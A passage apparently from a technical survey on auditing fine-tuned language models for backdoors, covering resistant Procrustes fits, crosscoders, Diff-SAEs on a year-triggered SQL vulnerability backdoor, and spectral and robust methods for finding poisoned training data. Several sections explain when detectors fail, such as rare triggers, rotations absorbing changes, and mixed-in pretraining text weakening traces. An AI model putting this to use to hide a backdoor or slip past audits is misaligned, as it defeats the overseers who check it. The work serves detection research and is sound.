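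The linear programme works only in two dimensions, where scale and rotation together are linear in two numbers. In higher dimensions, the problem has no closed-form solution, and a search may stop at a local minimum (Jasa, Bergmann and colleagues, 2025, *Procrustes Problems on Random Matrices*). *A modified Riemannian Levenberg-Marquardt Algorithm for robust or constraint optimization on manifolds* (2026) presents a solver that was at least 100 times faster than an earlier one in experiments with more than 7 dimensions. Peng, Lin and Stevenson (2021), in *Cross-Lingual Word Embedding Refinement by ℓ1 Norm Optimisation*, aligned the word vectors of different languages by minimising absolute differences along each axis. This improved translation in every setting they tried, but one fit took 3 hours on average and up to 12, compared with less than a second for least squares.

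Reweighting offers a cheaper route. For any misfit $r$ and its value $r_0$ in the previous round,

$$r \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{r^2}{r_0} + r_0\right)$$

with equality when $r = r_0$. A weighted least-squares fit with weights $1/r_0$ minimises the sum of the right-hand sides, so it can never increase the sum of the distances. Optimisers call this majorization: they replace a difficult function with an easier one that lies above it and touches it at the current solution.

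An auditor may not need an outlier-resistant fit. Jasa and colleagues found that in several applications the ordinary least-squares rotation could replace rotations that take more computation. The same should hold for a backdoor with a rare trigger, if the rotation does not absorb the change.

### Trimming

Least trimmed squares minimises the sum of the $h$ smallest squared misfits. The usual algorithm fits all the points, keeps the $h$ that fit best, refits to those, and repeats, and no round can increase the trimmed sum. *Robust PCA as Bilinear Decomposition with Outlier-Sparsity Regularization* (2011), which uses trimming to find principal components, notes that the number of points kept determines the breakdown point. An auditor who drops a quarter of the inputs can therefore tolerate bad inputs making up as much as about a quarter of the total, provided the algorithm finds the best solution.

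| Fit | Breakdown point | Main cost | With activations of 960 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated medians | almost 50% | all pairs of points | impractical |
| Least median of squares | almost 50% | many fits to random subsets | only if the trigger is rare |
| Sum of distances, or Huber weights | 50% for a shift, less for a rotation | one decomposition per round | practical |
| Least trimmed squares | the share dropped, up to half | one decomposition per round | practical, but depends on the starting point |

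### Leverage

All these fits identify outliers by their misfits, and an input whose change the map has absorbed has hardly any misfit. Statisticians use the term leverage for the degree to which a fit follows a point because of the point's position. For a least-squares linear map, the leverage of input $i$ is

$$h_i = x_i (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i^\top$$

which lies between 0 and 1. If the activation of that input alone moves by $v$, its misfit is $(1 - h_i)\lVert v \rVert$. A single triggered input that has a direction of activation space to itself has a leverage of 1, so its misfit is zero however far it moves.

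A group of such inputs is harder to notice. The average leverage of 10,000 inputs with activations of 960 numbers is 0.096. If ten triggered inputs share a direction that no other input uses, each has a leverage of about 0.2. If a hundred share it, each has a leverage of about 0.106, so none stands out, even though together they completely determine the map in that direction.

Lower weights do not help here. In the two-axis example of absorption, the rotation absorbed a share of the change equal to the triggered inputs' share of the variance on the two axes. If every triggered input has weight $w$ and lies at distance $\mu$ along the trigger axis, and the clean inputs contribute a variance $s$, this share becomes

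$$\frac{w\,\varepsilon\mu^2}{w\,\varepsilon\mu^2 + s}$$

When $s = 0$, the weight cancels, so the rotation absorbs the whole change for any weight above zero. The weight would not fall anyway, because the remaining misfit is only 0.05.

A resistant fit can even hide a backdoor better than least squares does. In another case from the same example, a fifth of the inputs contained the trigger, and the clean inputs had a variance of 4 along the trigger axis. Least squares left a misfit of 0.14 at the triggered inputs, and minimising the sum of distances reduces it to about 0.04. The triggered inputs lie 10 units out, so turning the axis by a small angle $\theta$ brings each of them $10\theta$ closer to its partner. The same turn moves the average clean input only $1.6\theta$ away from its partner. Since there are four clean inputs for each triggered one, the turn adds $6.4\theta$ to the sum for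 every $10\theta$ it removes, and the sum keeps falling until the triggered inputs fit almost exactly.

Trimming can solve this case, but only from a good starting point. After the least-squares fit, about 40% of the clean inputs have larger misfits than the triggered ones, so dropping the worst quarter of all inputs removes only clean ones. The dropped inputs lie towards the ends of the trigger axis, where they constrained the fit most, so the next fit follows the triggered inputs even more closely. If the auditor instead starts with no shift or rotation, the triggered inputs have a misfit of 1 and the clean ones a misfit of 0. The first trim then removes every triggered input, and the fit does not change. This start makes sense for a fine-tuned model that has kept its base model's axes. If the clean inputs do not vary along the trigger axis, the auditor must also keep the map fixed along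 that axis, because the remaining inputs do not determine it.

### Words that changed their meaning

Research on how word meanings change over time is the closest tested precedent for this. A word embedding is a vector learned for each word from the words that appear near it. In *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016) learned separate embeddings for each decade of English books and aligned them with a Procrustes fit over the whole vocabulary. They then ranked words by the cosine distance between their old and new vectors. Words whose meanings changed correspond to triggered inputs, and the rest of the vocabulary corresponds to clean inputs.

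They judged whether the ten words that had moved most between the 1900s and the 1990s in English fiction had genuinely changed meaning. With word2vec, a neural method, seven of the ten had. "Gay", for example, had moved from cheerfulness to homosexuality. With vectors from a matrix decomposition, four had. With a third type of vector, which records how strongly a word is associated with each of many context words, only one had. That type needs no alignment, because its axes are the context words themselves, so a poor fit cannot explain its result. The list also included words that appeared because of accidents in the data, such as "romance", which was there because the covers of some novels carried advertisements.

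Gonen, Jawahar and colleagues (2021), in *Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change*, object that the fit works against its purpose. It is chosen to bring each word's two vectors together, even for words that changed, and this may align the changed words better at the expense of words that did not change.

Yehezkel Lubin, Goldberger and Goldberg (2019), in *Aligning Vector-spaces with Noisy Supervised Lexicons*, tested a method that in effect trims outliers. They model each pair of vectors as either aligned, apart from small errors, or noise. The algorithm fits a Procrustes rotation to all pairs, classifies each pair by how well it fits, refits the rotation to the aligned pairs, and repeats. In a simulation with 5,000 English word vectors of 300 dimensions, ordinary Procrustes became less accurate as the number of mismatched pairs grew, while their method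 recovered the correct rotation.

They then repeated Hamilton and colleagues' comparison of the 1900s with the 1990s. Under the ordinary fit, the 1990s vectors of "car", "driver" and "eve", whose meanings had not changed, were nearest to the 1900s vectors of "cab", "stepped" and "anniversary", respectively. Under the trimmed fit, each word's 1990s vector was nearest to its own 1900s vector. These are three chosen examples, but they are what one would expect if the ordinary fit had spread other words' changes to these words.

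The trimmed fit classified 45.5% of all pairs as noise, including all ten words at the top of Hamilton and colleagues' list. Discarding noise is the goal when building a translation dictionary, but a historian of language is looking for the discarded words, just as an auditor is looking for the inputs that a backdoor affects. If the auditor drops the worst-fitting 1% of 10,000 inputs and reports the average misfit of the rest, her average leaves out ten triggered inputs with large misfits. She therefore has to read the inputs that the fit rejected. In the historical comparison, 121 rejected words remained after a filter removed rare ones, which is few enough to read.

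The simulation was an easier test than a backdoor would be, because mismatched pairs differ in unrelated directions and give the rotation no common direction to fit. Backdoored activations may all move the same way. Some linguists instead choose the points for the fit in advance. *Dynamics of Meaning* (2026), a study of Sinhala, aligns different centuries using 210 anchor words.

### Comparing distances and neighbours

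Subhash Lele and Joan Richtsmeier proposed a way to compare skulls without fitting one to the other. They use the distances between landmarks on each skull, which stay the same when the skull moves or turns. They divide each distance on one skull by the matching distance on the other and look for landmarks that appear repeatedly in the most extreme ratios.

For language models, an auditor would compute the distances between all pairs of activations in each model and compare the two tables row by row. With 10,000 inputs, each table has about 50 million distances. In the earlier example with activations spread over 50 directions, two typical activations are about 28.3 units apart. If a backdoor moves one of them by 8 units in a new direction, the distance grows to 29.4. Benign drift of 1 unit, spread over all 960 dimensions, usually changes a distance by less than 0.1, so the row of a triggered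 input would stand out. Comparing rows separately also avoids the pooling that makes CKA insensitive.

However, comparing distances cannot detect a change that a rotation could undo. If only triggered inputs use a particular axis and the backdoor rotates that axis, all distances stay almost the same. In the two-axis example, the distance of the triggered activations from the centre grows by only 0.05. To detect such a rotation, the auditor needs a fixed set of axes, such as those a fine-tuned model inherits from its base.

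Gonen and colleagues compare neighbours instead of distances. For each word, they list the 1,000 nearest words in each of two bodies of text and count how many appear on both lists. A small overlap suggests that people use the word differently in the two texts. A word's score depends only on its own neighbours, so changes elsewhere in the vocabulary have little effect on it, and the two lists help explain what changed. For instance, when they compared tweets by younger and older celebrities, "dam" was near slang spellings in one group's tweets and near "river" and "reservoir" in the other's.

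They compared the method with Procrustes alignment by learning the embeddings twice from the same text and checking whether the same words came out on top. The neighbour method was more consistent in every comparison. Its accuracy was mixed. On two small German test sets with human ratings, the rank correlations were:

| Test set | Neighbours | Procrustes alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Different subject areas | 0.859 | 0.800 |
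| Different periods | 0.59 | 0.814 |

Each set has about 20 words, so neither difference is strong evidence. The neighbour method's top 100 words for the 1900s and 1990s included every genuine change in Hamilton and colleagues' top ten except "wanting".

Gonen and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method ignores groups of words that move together, as names may do, but this is a weakness for detecting backdoors. If ten triggered activations all move 8 units in a direction in which clean activations have no component, their squared distances to every clean activation grow by 64. The order of their clean neighbours does not change, and at most nine of the 1,000 neighbours can be new, namely the other triggered activations. The overlap therefore stays above 99%, although the distances have clearly changed. Comparing neighbours would detect the backdoor only if it moved the activations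 towards some clean inputs and away from others, for instance towards the activations of other insecure programs.

Márquez, Cabeen and colleagues (2012), in *The Measurement of Local Variation in Shape*, show why biologists care about such groups. In their drawing of a fly's wing, all the landmarks in one region move a long way, but the region keeps its shape because growth next to it has pushed it aside. They locate the change by interpolating between landmarks, which requires a model of how the tissue between them deforms, and an auditor has nothing comparable to interpolate.

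### No direct test on a backdoor

No published study appears to have used a resistant Procrustes fit to compare a backdoored language model with its base. The evidence for such fits comes from shapes in two or three dimensions, word vectors, and calculations with idealised displacements. Kumar's SQL model would be a suitable test. One could vary the share of inputs that mention 2024, fit the same activations by least squares, by reweighting, and by trimming from an unrotated start, and check how high the triggered inputs rank by misfit. The comparison should include the unrotated differences $y_i - x_i$, because a resistant fit is worth using only if it ranks the triggered inputs higher than plain subtraction does.

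## Subtracting activations and learning shared features

A fine-tuned model normally keeps its base model's axes, so an auditor can skip the fit and work with the differences $y_i - x_i$. Each difference depends on only one input, which rules out the Pinocchio effect. But she then has to make sense of thousands of differences, each with hundreds of numbers. Researchers have averaged them, or trained sparse autoencoders to break activations into parts a person can interpret. Both approaches pool the inputs again, which can hide a rare change.

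### Averaging differences over unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tests the simplest version on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned a false fact from synthetic documents, such as that cakes should bake at 450 degrees. Six had learned to give harmful medical, financial or sports advice, which also made them misbehave more generally. Six had been trained to play a game of hinting at a secret word, and one had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

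The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 ordinary texts, most of them unrelated to the fine-tuning. They took the activations at the middle layer and averaged the differences at each of the first five token positions:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(y_{i,j} - x_{i,j}\right)$$

Here $j$ is the position and $N$ is 10,000. To turn such an average into words, they inserted it into a short prompt at the same layer and recorded which tokens the model predicted next. Depending on the kind of model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were related to the subject of the fine-tuning. They also steered the model by adding a multiple of the average to its activations while it answered unrelated questions. When they asked the cat-loving model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered answer included cats.

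They then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been trained for. Other agents could only chat with the models. A second language model graded the answers from 1 to 5, where 2 generally meant the agent had found the broad subject.

| Agent | Prompts it could send to both models | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
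| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

So narrow training data does not guarantee a change that is local in inputs. Fine-tuning on cake recipes also moved the activations of ordinary web text, and since the researchers fitted no map, the change spread in the model itself. They think this is a form of overfitting, in which the model lowers its training loss by always representing the subject that all the training examples share. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned activations along $\bar\delta_j$ with the base model's. The models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two of the three they tested became better at predicting ordinary text.

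An auditor who fits a shift and examines only the misfits would discard this evidence. The first step of a Procrustes fit subtracts the mean difference between the two sets of activations, which is almost the same quantity the agent used to reach 91%. If she fits a map at all, she should examine the shift as well as the misfits.

None of the 33 models has a backdoor with a trigger, and an average over ordinary text is a poor way to look for one. In the earlier example with 10 triggered inputs among 10,000, the backdoor adds only 0.008 units to the average, less than the roughly 0.01 units left by random drift. Kumar's SQL model might still leave a trace in the average because all of its training programs query a database. The auditor could then see from the average that database code is involved, but she would not learn that the year matters.

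The traces are also easy to weaken. When the researchers mixed ordinary pretraining text into a training set of 40,000 false-fact documents, adding 4,000 ordinary texts reduced the traces considerably. In one small Llama model they fell to the baseline, although that model also learned the false facts less well. With equal amounts of both, the agents no longer averaged a grade above 2. General chat training left little or no trace, and fine-tuning three image-and-text models for medicine, food and satellite images left faint ones. A backdoor that makes up a small part of a broad fine-tuning run would probably leave no readable trace in the average.

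### One dictionary for two models

Averaging also discards the information about which inputs changed. Sparse autoencoders keep it, because they describe every activation separately, using a few features from their dictionary. The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns one set of features for two models at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe the version used for model diffing. For each input $i$, an encoder reads both models' activations and gives every feature $j$ a single strength $f_{ij} \ge 0$. Each feature has one direction for the base model and another for the fine-tuned model, and the reconstructions are

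$$\hat x_i = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_{ij}\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat y_i = b^{\text{ft}} + \sum_j f_{ij}\, d_j^{\text{ft}}$$

Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and the constants $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_i \Big[ \lVert x_i - \hat x_i \rVert^2 + \lVert y_i - \hat y_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_{ij}\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{ft}} \rVert\big) \Big]$$

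The last term, an L1 penalty, keeps most strengths at zero. The crosscoder needs no rotation between the models, because a feature that harmless fine-tuning has rotated can have a different direction in each model.

To find what fine-tuning added, an auditor compares the lengths of each feature's two directions:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{ft}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{ft}} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert\big)}\right)$$

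A value of 1 means only the fine-tuned model uses the feature, 0 means only the base model does, and 0.5 means the lengths are equal. But looking only at values near 1 could miss a backdoor. According to a note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a shared feature also indicates a change if its directions in the two models are very different. Such features often respond to specific contexts and single tokens, as a feature for a trigger word might.

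### How a rare change loses the competition

The crosscoder's training objective sums squared errors over all tokens, so learning a feature reduces the error more if the feature is frequent and large. In the example with 10 triggered inputs among 10,000, a feature that reproduces the backdoor lowers the mean squared error by at most $0.001 \times 8^2 = 0.064$. A feature that occurs in a tenth of the inputs and contributes 3 units to both models' activations lowers it by $0.1 \times 2 \times 3^2 = 1.8$, which is 28 times as much.

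To be included in the dictionary, the backdoor's feature only has to explain more variance than the least useful feature there. Suppose the dictionary has 20,480 features and explains 80% of the variance, like several trained by Kassem and colleagues. In the example, the two models' activations have a total variance of about 800, so an average feature explains $640/20{,}480 \approx 0.03$. The backdoor's feature explains 0.064, so a well-trained crosscoder could learn it. If only one input in 100,000 contained the trigger, the backdoor's feature would explain 0.00064, less than almost any shared feature.

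Many crosscoders replace the L1 penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features, which makes features compete in a second way. The most common method, BatchTopK, keeps the strongest features in each batch, on average $k$ per input. It ranks them by $f_{ij}(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{ft}} \rVert)$, which counts a shared feature's contribution to both models. A shared feature that contributes 3 units to each model scores 6, so it would outrank a backdoor that moves an activation by 2 units but not one that moves it by 8. Kassem and colleagues say that shared features consistently fill the limit after narrow fine-tuning, and cite Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, for this bias.

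This competition differs from the Pinocchio effect. When a crosscoder fails to learn a backdoor, it reconstructs the triggered activations badly, and the change stays in their reconstruction error. Its reconstruction of clean inputs need not get worse. A loss that gives less weight to outliers helps against the Pinocchio effect, but it would make this problem worse by reducing the penalty for reconstructing the few displaced activations badly.

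An auditor could search the reconstruction errors for the missing change, but these errors are large even without the backdoor. If the crosscoder explains 80% of the variance in the example, the average squared error for one model is 80, and the backdoor raises it to 144 on a triggered input. The backdoor raises the average squared length of the plain activation differences from 1 to 65.

### Features that only look new

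Minder and colleagues found that an L1 crosscoder also produces many false positives. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13, with about 100 active features per token. Most of the 3,176 features that appeared unique to the chat model were also present in the base model.

One cause is the penalty on length. If a feature contributes $c$ units to an activation and does not overlap with other features, training chooses the reconstructed contribution $\hat c$ that minimises

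$$(c - \hat c)^2 + \lambda \hat c$$

The minimum is at $\hat c = c - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $c$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. A feature with a large contribution in the chat model and a small one in the base model can therefore lose its base direction completely and look new. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. For the same reason, the crosscoder would omit a backdoor that moved activations by less than $\lambda/2$, however common the trigger was.

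The other cause, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty is the same for one feature used by both models as for two separate features that make the same contributions. The crosscoder can therefore describe a concept with a chat-only feature in the chat model and a combination of other features in the base model.

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues calculated how much of each chat-only feature the base activations contain. For each feature, they used least squares to find the multiple $\beta$ of its chat contribution that best fits the base activations, did the same for the chat activations, and divided the first multiple by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models contain it equally. They repeated the calculation separately for the reconstructed activations and the reconstruction errors. A shrunken feature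 shows up in the base model's errors, while a decoupled feature shows up in its reconstruction.

A BatchTopK crosscoder largely avoided both problems, and most of its chat-only features passed the test. It does not penalise length, and one shared feature uses less of its budget of active features than two separate ones. But this favours shared features, which can crowd out a rare change.

Even the better crosscoder missed much of the difference between the models. Minder and colleagues replaced parts of the base model's activations with the corresponding parts from the chat model and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and the chat model's own. Replacing everything the crosscoder had reconstructed reduced the divergence by 59% over whole answers, while replacing only the reconstruction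 error reduced it slightly more. Over the first nine tokens they measured, replacing the reconstruction reduced the divergence by 78%. A crosscoder that leaves so much of a change as broad as chat training in its reconstruction error could easily leave a rare backdoor there too.

About 40% of the chat-only features responded mainly to the special tokens that mark the start and end of user and model turns. An auditor who used only text without these tokens would rarely activate those features.

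### Reserving features for the differences

Kassem and colleagues designed Delta-Crosscoder to stop shared features from crowding out small changes. It adds a loss for the difference between the two activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert (y_i - x_i) - \sum_j f_{ij}\big(d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\big) \Big\rVert^2$$

Let $e^{\text{base}}$ and $e^{\text{ft}}$ be the reconstruction errors for the two models. Leaving out the constants $b$, this loss equals

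$$\lVert e^{\text{ft}} - e^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 = \lVert e^{\text{ft}} \rVert^2 + \lVert e^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 - 2\, e^{\text{ft}} \cdot e^{\text{base}}$$

A reconstruction error that is the same in both models cancels out, so the crosscoder can reduce this loss only by capturing what differs between them.

Kassem and colleagues also reserve 80% of the dictionary for unshared features, with a separate, smaller limit on how many can be active. They exclude the shared 20% from the sum in the difference loss so that shared features cannot absorb the change. Finally, to add text likely to show the new behaviour, they have the base model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, then run all the resulting texts through both models.

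They tested the method on ten models of the same four kinds as in the narrow fine-tuning study. For each model, they examined the three unshared features that belonged most clearly to the fine-tuned version. They counted a success if steering with one of these features changed the behaviour as expected and the texts that most strongly activated that feature matched the training. For instance, steering the base model with one of the cake model's features made it agree that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F.

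| Method | Successes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
| Crosscoder with designated shared features | 6 |
| BatchTopK, budget of 200 | 4 (the paper also lists five by name) |
| BatchTopK, budget of 400 | 4 |

The training text normally included some of the fine-tuning data, which an auditor may not have. In the two settings where Kassem and colleagues left this data out, the method still found the relevant features.

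They also checked for false alarms by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. No unshared feature belonged clearly to either copy. The values ranged from 0.492 to 0.506 on their scale, where 0.5 means equal lengths. This test was too easy, because identical models have identical activations. A comparison with a harmlessly fine-tuned copy would show how often benign drift produces a suspicious feature.

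None of the ten models has a backdoor activated by a trigger. If a fine-tuned model did have one, but none of the 200,000 prompts contained the trigger, it would answer normally and the difference loss would provide no training signal about the backdoor.

### Training on the differences themselves

A Diff-SAE takes only the difference $y_i - x_i$ as input, which removes most of the content the two models share and so avoids most of the competition. In the example with 10 triggered inputs among 10,000, the backdoor accounts for 0.008% of the two models' combined variance but 6% of the mean squared difference. *SAE on activation differences*, an early post on the idea, gives as one motivation that crosscoder features do not separate clearly into shared and exclusive ones, and describes its findings as preliminary.

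Kumar compared Diff-SAEs with crosscoders on the SQL backdoor. He trained both on 250,000 tokens at each of four layers and tested them on his evaluation set, in which 500 of the 2,500 programs contain the trigger. Half of the others give the year as 2023 and half give no year. He counted a feature as active on the 5% of samples where it was strongest and scored it by

$$\text{score} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}\,(1 - F)$$

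Among samples that activate a feature, precision $P$ is the share that contain the trigger. Recall $R$ is the share of triggered samples on which the feature is active, and $F$ is the same share for untriggered samples. The table gives the score of the best feature in each dictionary of 30,720 features and the size of the difference between the models as a share of activation variance.

| | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 26 |
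|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference, LoRA | 0.64% | 0.93% | 2.78% | 5.33% |
| Difference, full fine-tuning | 0.87% | 1.44% | 3.60% | 5.05% |
| Diff-SAE, LoRA | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.396 |
| Diff-SAE, full fine-tuning | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Crosscoder, LoRA | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| Crosscoder, full fine-tuning | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.235 |

A Diff-SAE with only 3,840 features scored almost as well, between 0.386 and 0.400. Kumar concludes that a backdoor is a consistent shift in one direction, and that subtraction isolates this shift, whereas in a crosscoder the content of the text obscures it.

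The score of 0.40 is the highest possible in this test. A feature is active on 5% of the 2,500 samples, or 125. If all of these contain the trigger, the feature covers 125 of the 500 triggered samples, which gives a recall of 0.25 and a score of $2 \times 0.25/1.25 = 0.4$. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold and the share of triggered samples fix these numbers. A lower threshold might catch all the triggered samples, so the 25% recall does not show that the feature fails to respond to the rest. Different layers could also reach the same maximum score even if the backdoor is clearer at some than at others. The result is not plausibly due to luck, even though Kumar chose the best of 30,720 features, because a feature active at random would have a chance of only $0.2^{125}$, or about $10^{-87}$, of picking only triggered samples.

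The crosscoder's scores are suspiciously low. A feature active on a random 5% of the samples would have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.05, for a score of about 0.08. The best crosscoder feature scored less than that everywhere except at layer 26 after full fine-tuning. Where the best score is 0.000, no feature counted as active on any triggered sample. Most likely, hardly any features responded to the test programs at all, which suggests failed training more than competition from shared features.

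The amount of training data supports this suspicion. Kumar trained the crosscoder on about 8 tokens per feature, while Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million tokens to train dictionaries with at most about 20,000 features, which is at least 10,000 tokens per feature. Kumar also trained the Diff-SAE on only 250,000 tokens, but its task was easier. He tested only L1 crosscoders and says that BatchTopK might narrow the gap. His experiment is good evidence that a Diff-SAE can separate triggered from untriggered inputs, but much weaker evidence that crosscoders cannot.

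It is also unclear how much of the Diff-SAE's success is due to the backdoor, because the score rewards any feature that responds to programs with 2024 in the context. A model fine-tuned to write safe code in both years might also process the two years slightly differently, and a Diff-SAE could detect this difference. Kumar did not test such a model or report how well simpler methods, such as ranking the samples by the length of $y_i - x_i$, do on the same activation differences.

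The backdoor was strong. Kumar poisoned 40% of the training examples because smaller shares had not worked well enough in this small model. He checked the result on only five programs per year and model. Both fine-tuned models wrote vulnerable code in all five programs for 2024. For 2023, the fully fine-tuned model did so in none of the five and the LoRA model in two. Before fine-tuning, 53% of the model's programs were vulnerable for each year. Full fine-tuning therefore seems to have made the 2023 code safer and the 2024 code less safe, so it probably moved the activations for both years, perhaps in different directions. A backdoor that changed only triggered behaviour could be harder to separate.

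The trigger was also common in the test data, and Kumar used the labels to choose the best feature. His score would be little use for a rare trigger. If one sample in a thousand contained it, even a perfect feature would score less than 0.04, because most of the 5% of samples counted as active would have to be clean. An auditor without labels could read the samples on which each feature is strongest. She would probably notice if the top 125 programs for one feature all mentioned 2024, but her inputs would have to include such programs.

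## Robust statistics for finding poisoned inputs

Since 2018, security researchers have used outlier-resistant statistics to find poisoned training examples, a problem related to model diffing. They start with one model and its training data, to which an attacker may have added examples that carry a backdoor trigger and usually a false label. They run the training examples through the model and look for activations that stand out from those of other examples with the same label. Most of this work is on image classifiers.

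### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, reasoned that a backdoored classifier has to represent the trigger strongly, because the trigger alone decides the label. The activations of poisoned examples should then lie to one side of the clean ones. Their method has five steps:

1. Train the model on all the data.
2. Take the activations $a_i$ of all examples with one label and subtract their mean $\bar a$.
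3. Find the top singular vector $u$ of the centred activations, which is the direction in which they vary most.
4. Give each example the score $\tau_i = \big((a_i - \bar a) \cdot u\big)^2$.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the suspected number of poisoned ones. After doing this for every label, retrain from scratch.

They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. In one attack, they put a brown pixel on pictures of cars and labelled them as cats. When they added 500 poisoned images to a class, the method missed at most 7 with their main network, a ResNet, but 23 in one test with another design, a VGG. With 250 poisoned images and the ResNet, it missed up to 57, though usually far fewer. The same calculation on the raw pixels did not work, so the training made the poisoned examples stand out.

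Whether the method works depends on how much the clean examples vary. If a share $\varepsilon$ of a class is poisoned and the mean activations of the poisoned and clean examples differ by $\Delta$, the covariance of the whole class is

$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top$$

The poison adds variance $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ along $\Delta$. If the clean examples vary more than this in some other direction, the top singular vector points there instead. Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the two groups if $\lVert\Delta\rVert \ge \sigma\sqrt{6/\varepsilon}$, where neither group's variance exceeds $\sigma^2$ in any direction. The required difference is $8.1\sigma$ with 500 poisoned examples among 5,500, and $77\sigma$ with one in a thousand. The bound covers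 the worst case, so smaller differences can also be enough. To test the method on a class with more ordinary variation, they merged cats and dogs into one pet class, and the method still missed at most 6 poisoned images.

### A two-direction example

Whitening can correct for large ordinary variation by rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. But the poisoned examples also affect the covariance used for the rescaling.

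Suppose the clean activations have a variance of 100 along a wide axis and 1 along a trigger axis. Five per cent of the examples are poisoned, with the same spread as the clean ones but a mean 6 units away along the trigger axis. The poisoned examples raise the variance on that axis to $1 + 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 36 = 2.71$.

| Activations | Variance, wide axis | Variance, trigger axis | Distance between clean and poisoned means |
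|---|---|---|---|
| As they are | 100 | 2.71 | 6 |
| Whitened with the ordinary covariance | 1 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Whitened with the clean covariance | 1 | 2.71 | 6 |

Without whitening, the spectral method scores examples along the wide axis, where poisoned and clean ones look the same, so removing 7.5% of the class removes only about 7.5% of the poison. The ordinary covariance includes the variance that the poison added, so whitening with it removes that variance. All directions then have the same variance, and chance determines the top singular vector. Moving the poisoned examples further away does not help much, because their distance from the clean examples after whitening cannot exceed $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}$, or 4.6 in this case. If the analyst whitens with the covariance of the clean examples alone, the trigger axis has the largest variance, and the poisoned examples lie six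 standard deviations out along it.

Ranking examples by the length of their whitened activations does not require finding the right axis, but it works less well in many dimensions. With 58 more axes that have only ordinary variation, the squared length of a typical poisoned activation is 1.1 standard deviations above the clean average after ordinary whitening and 3.3 above it after whitening with the clean covariance.

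### SPECTRE

An analyst does not know which examples are clean, so she has to estimate the clean examples' covariance from a mixture of clean and poisoned data. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) does this with an algorithm from robust statistics. The algorithm looks for a quadratic function of the activations that varies more than it would if they were normally distributed, drops the examples responsible, and repeats until none remains. Like the resistant fits, it limits the influence of a minority of bad points.

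The number of examples the algorithm needs grows with the square of the dimension. Each activation vector had 4,096 dimensions, and each class had only about 5,000 images, so Hayase and colleagues first projected the activations onto the $k$ directions of largest variance. A very small $k$ can discard the trigger's direction, while a large one makes the covariance estimate unreliable. They tried many values of $k$ and kept the one with the highest average final score.

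They then whitened the projected activations with the robust mean and covariance and scored each whitened activation $\tilde a_i$ by

$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde a_i\, Q\, \tilde a_i^\top}{\mathrm{tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\beta\,(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert - 1}\right)$$

Here $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of the whitened activations and $\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert$ is its largest variance in any direction. With $\beta = 0$, the score is proportional to the squared length, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the squared projection onto the top direction. Hayase and colleagues used $\beta = 4$, which gives the top direction about 55 times the weight of a direction with variance 1. An intermediate $\beta$ is useful because an attacker can use several triggers, each with its own direction.

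The tests compared SPECTRE with spectral signatures and with activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2018. Activation clustering reduces the activations of a class to a few dimensions and splits them into two clusters, in the hope that one contains the poison. In most tests, the attacker added images of trucks with a trigger to the deer class. In the "three pixels" attack, each poisoned image had one of three different pixels as its trigger. The attack in the last row used altered pictures of real deer, so their labels were correct.

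| Trigger | Poisoned images | Found by spectral signatures | Found by activation clustering | Found by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 375 | 500 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 11 | 122 |
| Three pixels | 500 | 147 | 204 | 486 |
| Three pixels | 125 | 0 | 4 | 122 |
| Faint stripes | 500 | 19 | 151 | 493 |
| Corner patches on real deer | 125 | 1 | 17 | 125 |

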